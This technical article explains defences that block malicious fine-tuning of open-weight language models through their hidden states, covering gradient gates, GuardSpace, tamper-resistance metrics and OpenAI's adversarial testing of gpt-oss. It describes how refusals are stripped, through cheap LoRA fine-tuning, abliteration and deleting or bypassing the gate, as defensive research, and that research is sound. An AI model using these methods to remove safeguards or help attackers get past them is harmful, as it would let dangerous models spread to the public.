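# Representation-level blocking: protecting released models from malicious fine-tuning through their hidden states

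## Open weights, fine-tuning and hidden states

Representation-level blocking is a way to protect a language model whose weights are public. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds to text. Anyone who has them can train the model further. In malicious fine-tuning, someone does this to make the model answer requests it used to refuse, or do harmful things it could not do before. To prevent this, the developer changes the model before release so that it detects harmful training examples by their hidden states, the numbers they produce inside the model, and stops or weakens learning from them, whatever the intent of the person training it.

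### What release gives away

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the DeepSeek models. Lambert and Brand (2026), who track about 1,500 mainline open models, describe them as the foundation of an ecosystem that researchers, entrepreneurs and policy advisors depend on.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the practical benefits of open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Users can run these models privately, without sending data to the provider, and pay only for computing. They can adapt a model to their own tasks, and no provider can change or retire their copy. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, is impossible without the weights. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), by Thinking Machines, which releases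 such models itself, argues that without strong open models, expertise in training could end up in a few laboratories, leaving everyone else less able to understand or govern the technology. Much of the value of open weights depends on benign fine-tuning, meaning further training for a legitimate purpose, and would be lost if a defence blocked all further training.

The drawback of open weights is that release cannot be undone. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. AISI points out that the developer permanently loses these options once the weights are public. If the developer discovers a flaw a month later, it remains in every copy already downloaded. Any protection meant to stay with the model must therefore be built in before release.

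How much this matters depends on what the models can do, and they are not far behind the best closed ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in June 2026, performed about as well on cyberattack tasks as closed models 4 to 7 months older. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the next version could build complete cyber exploits on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work at Anthropic, which sells closed models and has an interest in the comparison, but AISI, which has no such interest, also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models.

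### From tokens to hidden states

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding layer turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers called a Transformer, the standard design for language models. Each layer computes an update to each token's vector, using information from other tokens in the text, and adds it to the vector, whose length stays the same. The resulting vector is the token's hidden state, or representation, at that layer. After the last layer, an output layer converts hidden states into probabilities for the next token.

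Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) write $h_x = f^{(k)}(x)$ in *Gradient Immunity* for the hidden states of a text $x$ after $k$ layers. These form a table with one row for each of the text's $L$ tokens, and each row is a vector of length $D$. A token's hidden state depends on both the token and its context, so the word "culture" gets different vectors in a passage on opera and in one on bacteria. Texts with related content often, but not always, produce related hidden states, which gives a defender some hope of telling harmful examples from harmless ones from their hidden states.

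### How a gradient changes the weights

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For each example the model computes its prediction, and a loss function scores how far the prediction is from the desired text. Training then needs to know, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. This quantity is the gradient. The training program shifts each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

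$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Backpropagation is the procedure that finds all the gradients. It starts at the loss and works back through the layers towards the input, using the chain rule of calculus at each step.

A toy network with one number per layer shows what this means for blocking. Let

$$h_1 = w_1 x, \qquad h_2 = w_2 h_1, \qquad y = w_3 h_2, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(y - t)^2$$

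with input $x = 1$, weights $w_1 = 2$, $w_2 = 3$, $w_3 = 1$, and target $t = 4$. The network computes $h_1 = 2$, $h_2 = 6$ and $y = 6$, which is 2 too high. Going backwards, the gradient at the output is $y - t = 2$. At $h_2$ it is $2 \times w_3 = 2$, and at $h_1$ it is $2 \times w_2 = 6$. The gradient for each weight is the gradient at its layer's output times the layer's input.

Now add a backward gate at $h_2$: a rule that leaves the forward computation alone but sets the gradient to zero for this example.

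| Gradient for | Ordinary training | With the gate at $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $w_3$ (after the gate) | $2 \times 6 = 12$ | $12$ |
| $w_2$ (before the gate) | $2 \times 2 = 4$ | $0 \times 2 = 0$ |
| $w_1$ (before the gate) | $6 \times 1 = 6$ | $0 \times 1 = 0$ |

The network still outputs 6, so nobody using it would notice a difference. But the gradient at $h_2$ is zero, and every gradient further back contains it as a factor, so those gradients are zero too. Training on this example therefore doesn't change $w_1$ or $w_2$, even with a larger step size.

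Training still changes the weight after the gate. With a step size of 0.01, one ordinary update reduces the output from 6 to about 5.05; with the gate in place, updating $w_3$ alone reduces it to 5.28. The gate's position therefore matters, and Huang and colleagues put it after the final Transformer layer, so that all the Transformer layers come before it. The gate also has to be where gradients cannot bypass it. Each Transformer layer adds its result to the vector it received, so gradients could go around a gate placed inside a layer. The zero applies only to the example that triggered it, so harmless examples in the same training run still update the weights, as benign fine-tuning requires.

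Full fine-tuning updates all the weights in this way. Low-rank fine-tuning, usually called LoRA, trains far fewer numbers. It freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction, so that the layer uses $W + BA$, where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while $A$ and $B$ at rank 8 hold 65,536 between them, or 0.4% as many. The gradients for $A$ and $B$ come through the same chain, so a zero further up makes them zero, just as it does the gradient for $W$.

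### Why refusals come off so easily

A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Pretraining alone does not make it reliably refuse harmful requests, so developers add refusal training afterwards, using written examples or reinforcement learning on human preferences. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts this safety training as a form of fine-tuning too. Someone who later fine-tunes the model can therefore use the same kind of update to train it against refusing.

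Fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training with little data and computing. In early results collected in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B using LoRA and less than $200 of computing, and Yang and colleagues did something similar with roughly a hundred examples. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by AISI that a few dozen examples are enough to do this within minutes. The same paper notes that closed models have the same weakness when the provider offers fine-tuning as a service, although the provider can inspect the data and refuse the job.

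The usual explanation is that refusal training is shallow, because it changes whether the model answers but leaves in place most of what it would need to answer. Work from 2024 by Andrew Arditi and colleagues supports this. They found that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused a request (recounted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). If the explanation is right, a hundred harmful question-and-answer pairs on different topics would all push the model towards answering instead of declining, and their gradients would reinforce one another. Fine-tuning would only have to remove the refusals, without teaching the model subjects such as chemistry.

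Li and colleagues found that even purely benign examples can compromise the safety of instruction-tuned models. A defence that works by recognising harmful examples will let such data through. They also found that the success of fine-tuning attacks varies a lot between models and does not rise steadily with model size, so a result on one model does not reliably predict the result on another.

### Learning to comply and learning something new

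Suppose one model learned a lot of virology in pretraining but refuses requests for help with a dangerous pathogen, while another was not trained on the relevant literature. Fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful questions with answers that comply could make both models answer such requests, but only the first could give much useful help. The second would give vague or invented answers. To make it dangerous, an attacker would have to supply the missing knowledge, which requires different data, and probably much more of it.

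Defences differ in which of these they address. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) distinguishes itself from most model-side defences, which try to preserve refusals or general safety behaviour. It studies whether a released model can still acquire a particular capability from new, clean data. The paper counts filtered pretraining among the refusal-preserving methods, which seems wrong, since filtering is meant to keep the model from learning something. Thinking Machines regard removing specialised dangerous knowledge, by filtering or by later training, as an open research question.

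Huang and colleagues are concerned with compliance. They assume an attacker who has a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor and about a hundred question-and-answer pairs written to elicit prohibited behaviour. But a technical paper that explains a dangerous method may contain no harmful requests, and the hidden states it produces may resemble those produced by ordinary science. A defence built from harmful requests may therefore fail to detect it.

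### Attack success rate

The standard measure of compliance is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. Given $n$ test requests and a judge, human or automatic, that marks each response of model $M$ as harmful (1) or not (0), it is

$$\text{ASR}(M) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{IsToxic}(M, x_i)$$

where IsToxic is the name that Huang and colleagues give to the judge's verdict. A defence against malicious fine-tuning does well if the rate after the attack stays close to the rate before it.

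Models usually comply with some unsafe requests even before an attack. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a study of modified open-weight models, the unmodified models used for comparison complied with 19.2% of unsafe prompts on average. A compliance rate of 20% after an attack could therefore mean that the defence held completely or that it failed badly, depending on the model's rate before the attack. The rate also depends on which requests are used and how the responses are judged, so comparisons between papers are unreliable.

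The rate also doesn't measure the quality of the harmful answers. Training can damage a model so badly that it writes nonsense. The model may then score low, or it may score high because a lenient judge accepts nonsense that isn't a refusal. Huang and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only if the model also keeps its performance on ordinary tasks. *Guardrails Under Test*, from CTC at West Point, reports that models stripped of their refusals can perform measurably worse.

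### How many modified models there are

Thousands of models without refusals are already in circulation. The most detailed count, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), covers Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, from January 2024 to early March 2026. It identified 3,471 original models from which someone had deliberately removed the safeguards, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models that can run on consumer hardware. Production averaged about 89 originals a month until an automated tool appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. On the code-sharing site GitHub, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications built around these models and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. Released copies cannot be recalled, and although Hugging Face no longer carries the account of one redistributor that had published 936 of them, versions persist elsewhere.

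These totals are rough because they count repositories rather than distinct sets of weights, and a language model sorted them without a human check. Other counts use different definitions. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by NPR, gives over 6,000 models on Hugging Face in May 2026 for one removal technique alone, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker gives more than 6,500 in July under a slightly wider set of labels. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) had already counted 11,598, but its list includes Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model with no refusal training to remove. The growth is better established than any single total. Some of the demand is legitimate, and WYSU quotes specialists who see uses in cybersecurity research and in police simulations of terrorist attacks.

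Most of the recent growth does not come from fine-tuning. Abliteration, the technique that NPR counted, edits the weights directly to suppress the model's internal signal for refusal. The automated tool for abliteration accounted for 54% of new originals in 10a Labs' count for the first quarter of 2026. Because abliteration does not train on harmful examples, a defence that only blocks the gradients from those examples cannot stop it. Abliteration also teaches the model nothing new, so someone who wants a model to learn a dangerous skill that it lacks still has to train it.

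## What it means to raise the cost without anyone's cooperation

Huang and colleagues conclude that representation-level blocking can raise the cost of malicious fine-tuning without the attacker's cooperation. A defence that works without this cooperation may still depend on something the attacker can remove. A higher cost also means little unless we know which resources the attacker must spend, how much of them, and what else they could be used for.

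A practical defence can at best make harmful fine-tuning onerous, because nobody expects an open-weight model to resist it forever. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model.

### What has to hold after release

Some defences work only if the fine-tuner chooses to use them. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such defence, GuardSpace, for people who want to adapt a model to a legitimate task and keep its refusals. It makes a good contrast with representation-level blocking because both rely on the hidden states that harmful text produces.

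Before training, the user runs a few hundred harmful prompts through the model and records the vectors that enter each layer. The method then splits each weight matrix into a part that matters for those prompts, which stays frozen, and a remainder, which becomes the starting point for $A$ and $B$, the two thin matrices of low-rank fine-tuning. It also inserts a fixed matrix $P$, a projector, that turns the recorded harmful vectors into zero. For an incoming vector $x$ the layer computes

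$$(W' + BAP)\,x$$

where $W'$ is the frozen part. If $x$ comes from one of the harmful prompts, $Px = 0$ and the output is $W'x$, whatever training has done to $A$ and $B$. Suppose, in two dimensions, that harmful prompts always give vectors of the form $(c, 0)$. A projector that keeps only the second coordinate sends all of these to zero. A harmless vector $(1, 2)$ becomes $(0, 2)$, so training can still change how the layer treats it.

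Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics problems, with unsafe examples making up a tenth of the data. After ordinary low-rank fine-tuning, 56% of the model's answers to malicious prompts were harmful. With GuardSpace the share was 3.6%, close to the original model's 2.4%, and accuracy on the mathematics was slightly higher. When they left out the projector, the harmful share went back up to 52%. The projector therefore provides most of the protection for an honest user. An attacker can avoid that protection by not installing the projector, because nothing in a set of released weights forces anyone to install it.

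A provider that runs the training on its own machines can impose such a procedure. In this arrangement, called fine-tuning as a service, the customer uploads data and never holds the weights. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), by Domenic Rosati and colleagues, distinguishes this case from one where the attacker has the weights and can change the architecture, the loss function and the way the model runs. Publishing the weights gives every attacker this greater control.

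Huang and colleagues' version of representation-level blocking requires less of the user than GuardSpace does. Fine-tuners can train the exposed weights with any data, optimiser or training program, and need not know that the gate is there. But the gate has to stay where the provider put it. Huang and colleagues call this a partially protected release, in which most weights can be trained while a small safety component remains in place.

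The least demanding defences have no separate component that needs protecting. The developer filters the pretraining data, or adjusts the ordinary weights so that harmful training works poorly, and the attacker may then change any weight in the model. Even these defences assume that the attacker starts from the released weights. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), which concerns image generators, excludes attackers who train a replacement from scratch on the model's outputs, because no weight-level defence can stop them, even in principle.

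### Who keeps the gate in place

The gate doesn't need anyone's cooperation, but something has to enforce it. Someone who downloads the model and trains it in the usual way is subject to the gate without having agreed to it. But an attacker who knows about the gate can remove it, because the rule that sets gradients to zero is part of the training program, not the weights file, and the attacker runs that program on their own computer.

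Huang and colleagues exclude attacks that delete, bypass, replace or separately retrain the protected component from their threat model, because they assume these require far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. That assumption holds only if the provider has hardened the component. Huang and colleagues list several ways to do this, including freezing it, encrypting it and fusing it with neighbouring layers.

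Freezing marks some parameters as not to be updated, which prevents accidental changes, but whoever controls the training can ignore the mark. Encryption is stronger, but a model has to run, so the key must stay with the provider or inside secure hardware. Casper and colleagues discuss releases tied to particular hardware, releases that keep some layers on the provider's server, and homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it. They do not count any of these as open-weight in the usual sense, because users cannot run the whole model independently. Existing frameworks for homomorphic encryption can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, while the smaller of Huang and colleagues' two test models has 8 billion. A small part kept on a server may also be recoverable, since attackers in work on small models could easily reconstruct small hidden portions.

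Fusion is the only kind of hardening that would leave users in full possession of the model. Huang and colleagues' gate rescales the hidden states, and a second component then restores them. In fusion, the provider trains a single block to replace both the restoring component and the Transformer layer after it. The block needs rescaled hidden states, so removing the gate alone would feed it the wrong input and damage the model. An attacker would have to rebuild or retrain the fused block.

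Huang and colleagues give no figures for how much effort it takes to undo the fusion or how well the fused block reproduces the original model. They call this work a preliminary feasibility check. They fitted the block with limited data and computing, and say that it does not yet cover the full range of hidden states the model produces. Their description also assumes that a Transformer layer follows the gate, but in their main experiments the gate comes after the last layer. Their results on blocking therefore apply to people who leave the gate alone, such as careless users, attackers with standard tools who don't look closely, and customers of a fine-tuning service, where the provider holds the gate.

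### Making harmful training no better than starting over

The idea of defending an open model by increasing the resources an attacker needs goes back at least to Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*. They wanted a pretrained model that is useful for its intended tasks but so hard to adapt to a chosen harmful task that an adversary would rather start from scratch. They distinguished between making the attacker need more data and making the attacker need more computing.

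For data, they fix the number of examples $n$ and ask how much the pretrained model helps:

$$\mathcal{E}^{\,n}_{\text{data}}(\theta) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathcal{M}\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathcal{M}\big(f(\theta^r, D_n)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the released weights, $\theta^r$ for random weights, $D_n$ for the attacker's $n$ examples, $\mathcal{F}$ for the training procedures the attacker has the resources to try, and $\mathcal{M}$ for performance on the harmful task. If the best attack on the released model reaches 80% and the best attempt from random weights reaches 60%, the released model gives the attacker a 20-point advantage. An ideal self-destructing model gives an advantage of zero or less. The advantage in computing is the amount of computation the released model saves the attacker in reaching a fixed level of performance.

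The method simulates the attack in an inner loop, fine-tuning a copy of the model on the harmful task for several steps. An outer loop then adjusts the original weights so that this fine-tuning works less well, while keeping the model good at the desired task. The experiment used a very small language model and a set of professional biographies. The desired task was to identify the person's profession, and the blocked task was to identify the person's gender with the pronouns replaced by "they". Even when the attacker had 50 attempts at finding good training settings, the defended model was about as poor a starting point for the blocked task as random weights. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough, although the attacker could train for up to 1,000.

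This was a small demonstration on a known task, and it measured only how much data an attacker needed. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) still uses a similar standard of comparison. Under that standard, the harmful task should be harder to learn from the protected model's features than directly from the raw input. This is very demanding for a large language model, because starting from scratch means repeating the pretraining. A defence could fall far short of it and still deter most attackers.

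### Four conditions for a defence

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* turned the idea into a list of conditions. The defender first chooses a measure of harmfulness and a threshold $\phi$, the most harm it will accept.

- **Resistance.** Training on harmful data should not take the model past $\phi$. Resistance is strong if this holds however long the attacker trains, and weak if it holds only until the attacker's budget runs out.
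- **Stability.** The protected model should do about as well on harmless tasks as the original.
- **Generalization.** The defence should work against harmful examples that the defender never saw, ideally including examples of a different kind of harm.
- **Trainability.** Harmless fine-tuning should still work, in about as many steps as before.

The paper treats trainability as optional because a model that nobody can train is still protected. But it warns that without trainability, people with no bad intentions would have a reason to undo the defence. For an open-weight model, this seems a nearly decisive reason to require trainability, because much of the value of open weights comes from benign fine-tuning.

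Repeating a blocked example a thousand times changes the weights before the gate no more than showing it once, so those weights strongly resist an attacker who has only blocked examples. Any other example trains the model almost as if there were no gate. Counting updates is therefore a poor way to measure this kind of defence. The attacker mainly has to find data that the gate misses or remove the gate, so generalization and enforcement matter more than the length of training.

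### When an attack succeeds

To measure the cost of an attack one has to know when it has worked. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* sets two thresholds. An attack that produces weights $\theta_{\text{atk}}$ succeeds if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Perf}_{\mathcal{F}}(\theta_{\text{atk}})\big] > \epsilon_f \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Perf}_{\mathcal{R}}(\theta_{\text{atk}})\big] > \epsilon_u$$

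where $\text{Perf}_{\mathcal{F}}$ is performance in the forbidden domain, $\text{Perf}_{\mathcal{R}}$ is performance on normal tasks, and the averages run over the attacker's choice of data and the randomness of training. With $\epsilon_f = 40\%$ and $\epsilon_u = 50\%$, an attack that ends at 60% and 55% succeeds, while one that ends at 60% and 20% does not. The defence has a duty too: it may cost the released model only a small, fixed amount of normal performance.

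The second threshold excludes attacks that wreck the model. The paper's reason is that a wrecked model that does well on forbidden questions may have only fitted the attacker's data, without drawing on anything in the released model. That is sensible, but much depends on where the threshold is set. Taken literally, the condition that Huang and colleagues set allows no loss on ordinary benchmarks, so an attack that removes every refusal but lowers general accuracy by one point would count as a failed attack. Someone who wants a model only to write phishing emails may not care if it can no longer do algebra. For a defender worried about a particular misuse, $\epsilon_u$ should reflect the abilities that misuse requires.

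### What the attacker pays

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define cost as a number of updates. An attack $\mathcal{A}$ specifies which parameters to train, with what optimiser and what step size. Its cost against released weights $\theta$ is the first update at which the expected loss on the attacker's data falls to a level $\epsilon$:

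$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; \mathcal{A}) = \min\{\, t : \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon \,\}$$

If the loss never reaches the target, the number of updates required is infinite. Attackers choose their own methods, so a defence should be judged by the fewest updates needed across all the attacks they might use. If full fine-tuning needs 900 updates, low-rank fine-tuning 400 and a better choice of step size 150, the defence forces an attacker to make only 150 updates. Testing more attacks can lower this number but not raise it. A result for one attack therefore doesn't show how well the defence resists others, and any work the attacker does before training needs to be counted separately. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) also asks that defences be tested against an attacker who controls the training settings and has a given budget.

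Resistance to fine-tuning is hard to compare when some results are given in training examples and others in training steps. Casper and colleagues observe that research on defences often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while tests by outside teams put the best resistance at several hundred steps. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of standard attacks for comparing defences, repeats the contrast but gives both figures in steps. At eight examples per step, 300 steps use 2,400 examples, so part of the gap may come from the units. The rest is probably real, since outside testers have no reason to test a defence leniently.

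Neither unit is a good measure of money spent. A common rule of thumb puts training at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For a model with 8 billion parameters, 5,000 updates on eight texts of 2,048 tokens each take about $4 \times 10^{18}$ operations. A processor that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second would finish in under three hours. Casper and colleagues similarly note that even if a model resists thousands of steps, running them may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. In this range, a defence that multiplies the number of updates by ten adds only tens of dollars to the attacker's cost.

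Data may be a more serious obstacle, though Casper and colleagues regard that as unclear. An attacker can easily find a hundred harmful questions with compliant answers, but good material for teaching a model a dangerous skill may be scarce, and recognising it may take expertise the attacker lacks. The attacker also needs technical skill, which is the hardest requirement to quantify. Working out why a training run has no effect takes more understanding than starting one, but once one person has worked it out, others can copy the method or download the result.

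The attacker may also pay in lost capability, when the only training that gets past a defence leaves a worse model.

### Scoring a whole attack

Dahlgren and Muhamed try to combine safety and capability in one number. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, point out that most evaluations look at a model only before and after an attack, so that a defence which fails at step 50 can look the same as one which lasts 400 steps. They test the model every 100 steps and multiply its safety by its capability each time. The tamper resistance integral adds up these products over the attack:

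$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{Safety}(t) \cdot \text{Capability}(t)\, dt$$

Safety is the share of questions about hazardous biology the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The reported scores are all below 1, so they must be averages over the 500-step run.

They compared eleven models, including three versions of Llama 3 8B with published defences. The one defended by TAR, a method that rehearses attacks much as self-destructing models do, came last, with a score that the paper gives as 0.145 in one place and 0.161 in another. Its average safety was 0.917, but its average capability was only 0.144. A safety score of 0.917 means that the model got about 8% of the biology questions right, while guessing on these four-option multiple-choice questions would get 25%. The model was apparently failing to give usable answers at all, and the metric counted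 those failures as safety.

The low overall score corrects for this, and if a model is in that state when its developer releases it, the score is deserved. But suppose a model works well at release and breaks down only when someone trains it on harmful data. That is what a self-destructing model is meant to do, and the attacker ends up with nothing. The integral punishes it all the same, as two made-up models show:

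| | Safety × capability, steps 0–100 | Safety × capability, steps 100–500 | Average | Does the attacker get a useful harmful model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks down under attack | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.156 | No |
| Gives way at once | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.180 | Yes |

The model that withstood the attack scores lower than the one on which the attack succeeded. A fairer evaluation would measure usefulness at release and after benign fine-tuning, where losing it hurts legitimate users, and would judge the attack itself by the two thresholds. The integral is still useful for showing that a defence has gained safety by reducing capability, which a safety score alone would hide.

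Small differences between its scores mean little, because each test has 100 questions and chance alone can shift an accuracy by several points. The best of the three defended models scored 0.321, and an undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. Phi-3-Mini, which has no special defence against tampering, had the highest score, 0.358.

### How a short test can mislead

How long a test lasts can decide which defence looks better. Suppose we compare two hypothetical defences, and an attack succeeds if the model answers more than 30% of harmful requests and still scores above 50% on ordinary tasks.

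| Updates | Defence A: harmful answers | Defence A: ordinary tasks | Defence B: harmful answers | Defence B: ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 65% | 4% | 65% |
| 100 | 5% | 64% | 5% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 42% | 63% | 8% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 85% | 61% | 45% | 38% |

An evaluation that stopped at 100 updates would show both defences holding completely. By 1,000 updates, A has failed. B never fails by this definition, because by the time the model answers harmful requests, it is no longer very useful. But B does fail against an attacker who can accept a score of 35% on ordinary tasks.

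Limiting the number of examples an attacker has does not limit how long the attacker trains. Even the low-budget attacker that Huang and colleagues assume can train on the same few examples many times, and someone who can use a processor for an hour can usually use it overnight. A stated budget for the attacker must therefore also include the number of updates and the range of training settings.

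### The cheapest alternative

Attackers want a capability, and they seldom need it from one particular model. If breaking a defended model costs too much, they will get what they want some other way. The cost that a defence adds is therefore at most

$$\min(C_{\text{defended}},\, C_{\text{alternative}}) - C_{\text{undefended}}$$

Suppose stripping the refusals from an undefended model costs \$50, and a defence raises this to \$50,000. If adapting another model of equal ability costs \$200, the attacker will pay \$200 to do that instead. The defence has then raised the attacker's cost by \$150, and making it ten times stronger would not raise that cost further.

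Henderson and colleagues saw this problem in restrictions on who may download a model. Such restrictions work only if every developer able to train a similar model agrees to them, since a malicious actor can otherwise use an equally capable open one. The same holds for defences built into the model. They can add very little work for an attacker who only wants a model that complies with harmful requests, because thousands of models without refusals are already in circulation and using one requires no training.

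A defence can meaningfully hinder attackers when the new model does something dangerous that no available alternative does as well. An attacker then has to break the defence, accept a weaker model or wait. Once another developer releases an equally capable model without a defence, the wait ends and most of the added difficulty disappears. The difficulty would last longer if all the leading developers of open models used effective defences, but attackers would still have at least the capabilities of the older undefended models.

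### How OpenAI compared gpt-oss with what was available

OpenAI made this kind of comparison before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether an adversary could fine-tune the model to what it calls High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. In biology, High capability means giving novices meaningful help they could not otherwise get in creating known biological threats.

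*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests, in which the researchers played a much richer attacker than the one with a single processor. This attacker was a technically skilled group with strong training infrastructure and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but it could not train such a model from scratch. The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it for biology, with web browsing and specialist data, and for cybersecurity, on 264 hacking challenges.

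The attacked model stayed below OpenAI's closed model o3 on most tests, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. In biology it was generally the strongest open model. In tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. On most of OpenAI's own biology tests, however, some existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before the attack. In cybersecurity the extra training made little difference. The original model had never refused those tasks, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and clumsy tool use.

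Wallace and colleagues did not put the rival open models through the same malicious fine-tuning, which might have improved them too, so the real margin was probably smaller than the measured one. However, they list ways a determined attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss, such as using larger datasets or further pretraining on documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also note that building some of their biology datasets took more expertise than a novice is likely to have, which suggests that data and skill were larger obstacles than computing power. OpenAI was judging its own product, but it published the method, and the findings contributed to its decision to release. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

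The study measured what an attacker could gain from a model with ordinary refusal training and some filtering of its pretraining data. A developer who adds a gate could repeat the measurement with and without it to learn how much the gate reduces a well-funded attacker's gain, and whether the attacker could still gain more from this model than from others already available.

Wallace and colleagues themselves point out a weakness in comparing a release only with what is already available. Suppose each of ten successive releases is 3 points better than the best open model before it. Every developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, but together they have improved open models by 30 points, perhaps past the level they all meant to avoid. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to weigh the absolute risk of a release as well as the risk it adds.

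## How a layer can block the gradients of harmful examples

Huang and colleagues build their gate from a fixed matrix and a threshold. The gate uses the matrix to measure how far a hidden state is from those that harmful examples produce, and if the distance is below the threshold, it sets the example's gradient to zero. They also use the matrix in a cubic layer, which they designed to make these gradients vanish by itself. The layer can do this when used alone, but a second component has to undo its effect on the model's output, and this also undoes its effect on the gradients. The blocking therefore comes from the threshold rule and lasts only while that rule stays in place.

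### Two conditions

The general mechanism is called the Unidirectional Safety Gate. Huang and colleagues compare it to a diode, which conducts current in only one direction. Hidden states pass forward through the layer as usual, but the gradient for a prohibited text does not pass back.

Let $h_x$ be the hidden states that reach the layer for a text $x$, let $f(h_x, W)$ be the layer's output, where $W$ stands for its parameters, and let $\mathcal{L}$ be the loss. The first condition, forward normality, is that $f(h_x, W)$ is a valid output for every text in the defender's dataset. The second, backward blocking, is that every prohibited text satisfies

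$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_x} = 0$$

The definition says nothing about the gradients of other texts.

Taken literally, these conditions are too easy to meet. A layer that outputs the same vector for every input meets them, since its output is valid and its gradient is zero for every text, but it would make the model useless. A defender also needs the protected model to give the same answers as the original and to remain trainable on harmless texts. Huang and colleagues pursue both aims in their design, but unchanged answers are hard to combine with a zero gradient.

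### Directions that harmful examples leave empty

The null space of a matrix $H$ is the set of vectors $p$ for which $Hp = 0$. Each entry of $Hp$ is the dot product of $p$ with one row of $H$, so the null space contains exactly the vectors that are perpendicular to every row.

The defender runs the harmful question-and-answer pairs in the build set, the examples that define the protected region, through the original model. The defender then records each token's hidden state after the last Transformer layer and stacks these vectors as the rows of a matrix. The null space of this matrix consists of the directions orthogonal to every recorded hidden state.

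Next, the defender chooses perpendicular vectors of length 1 that together span the null space, writes them as the columns of a matrix $V$, and sets

$$W = VV^{\mathsf T}$$

Every recorded hidden state $h$, written as a row, satisfies $hV = 0$, so $hW = hVV^{\mathsf T} = 0$. Since $W$ is symmetric, $hW^{\mathsf T} = 0$ as well. For any other hidden state $h$, $hW$ is the part of $h$ that lies in the null space. The defender computes $W$ once, without training, and keeps it fixed.

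A three-dimensional example makes this easier to follow. Suppose the build set produces just two hidden states, $(2, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 3, 0)$. The vectors perpendicular to both are the multiples of $(0, 0, 1)$, so $V$ is that vector written as a column and

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying by this $W$ keeps the third coordinate and sets the other two to zero. Both harmful vectors become zero, while $(1, 1, 1)$ becomes $(0, 0, 1)$.

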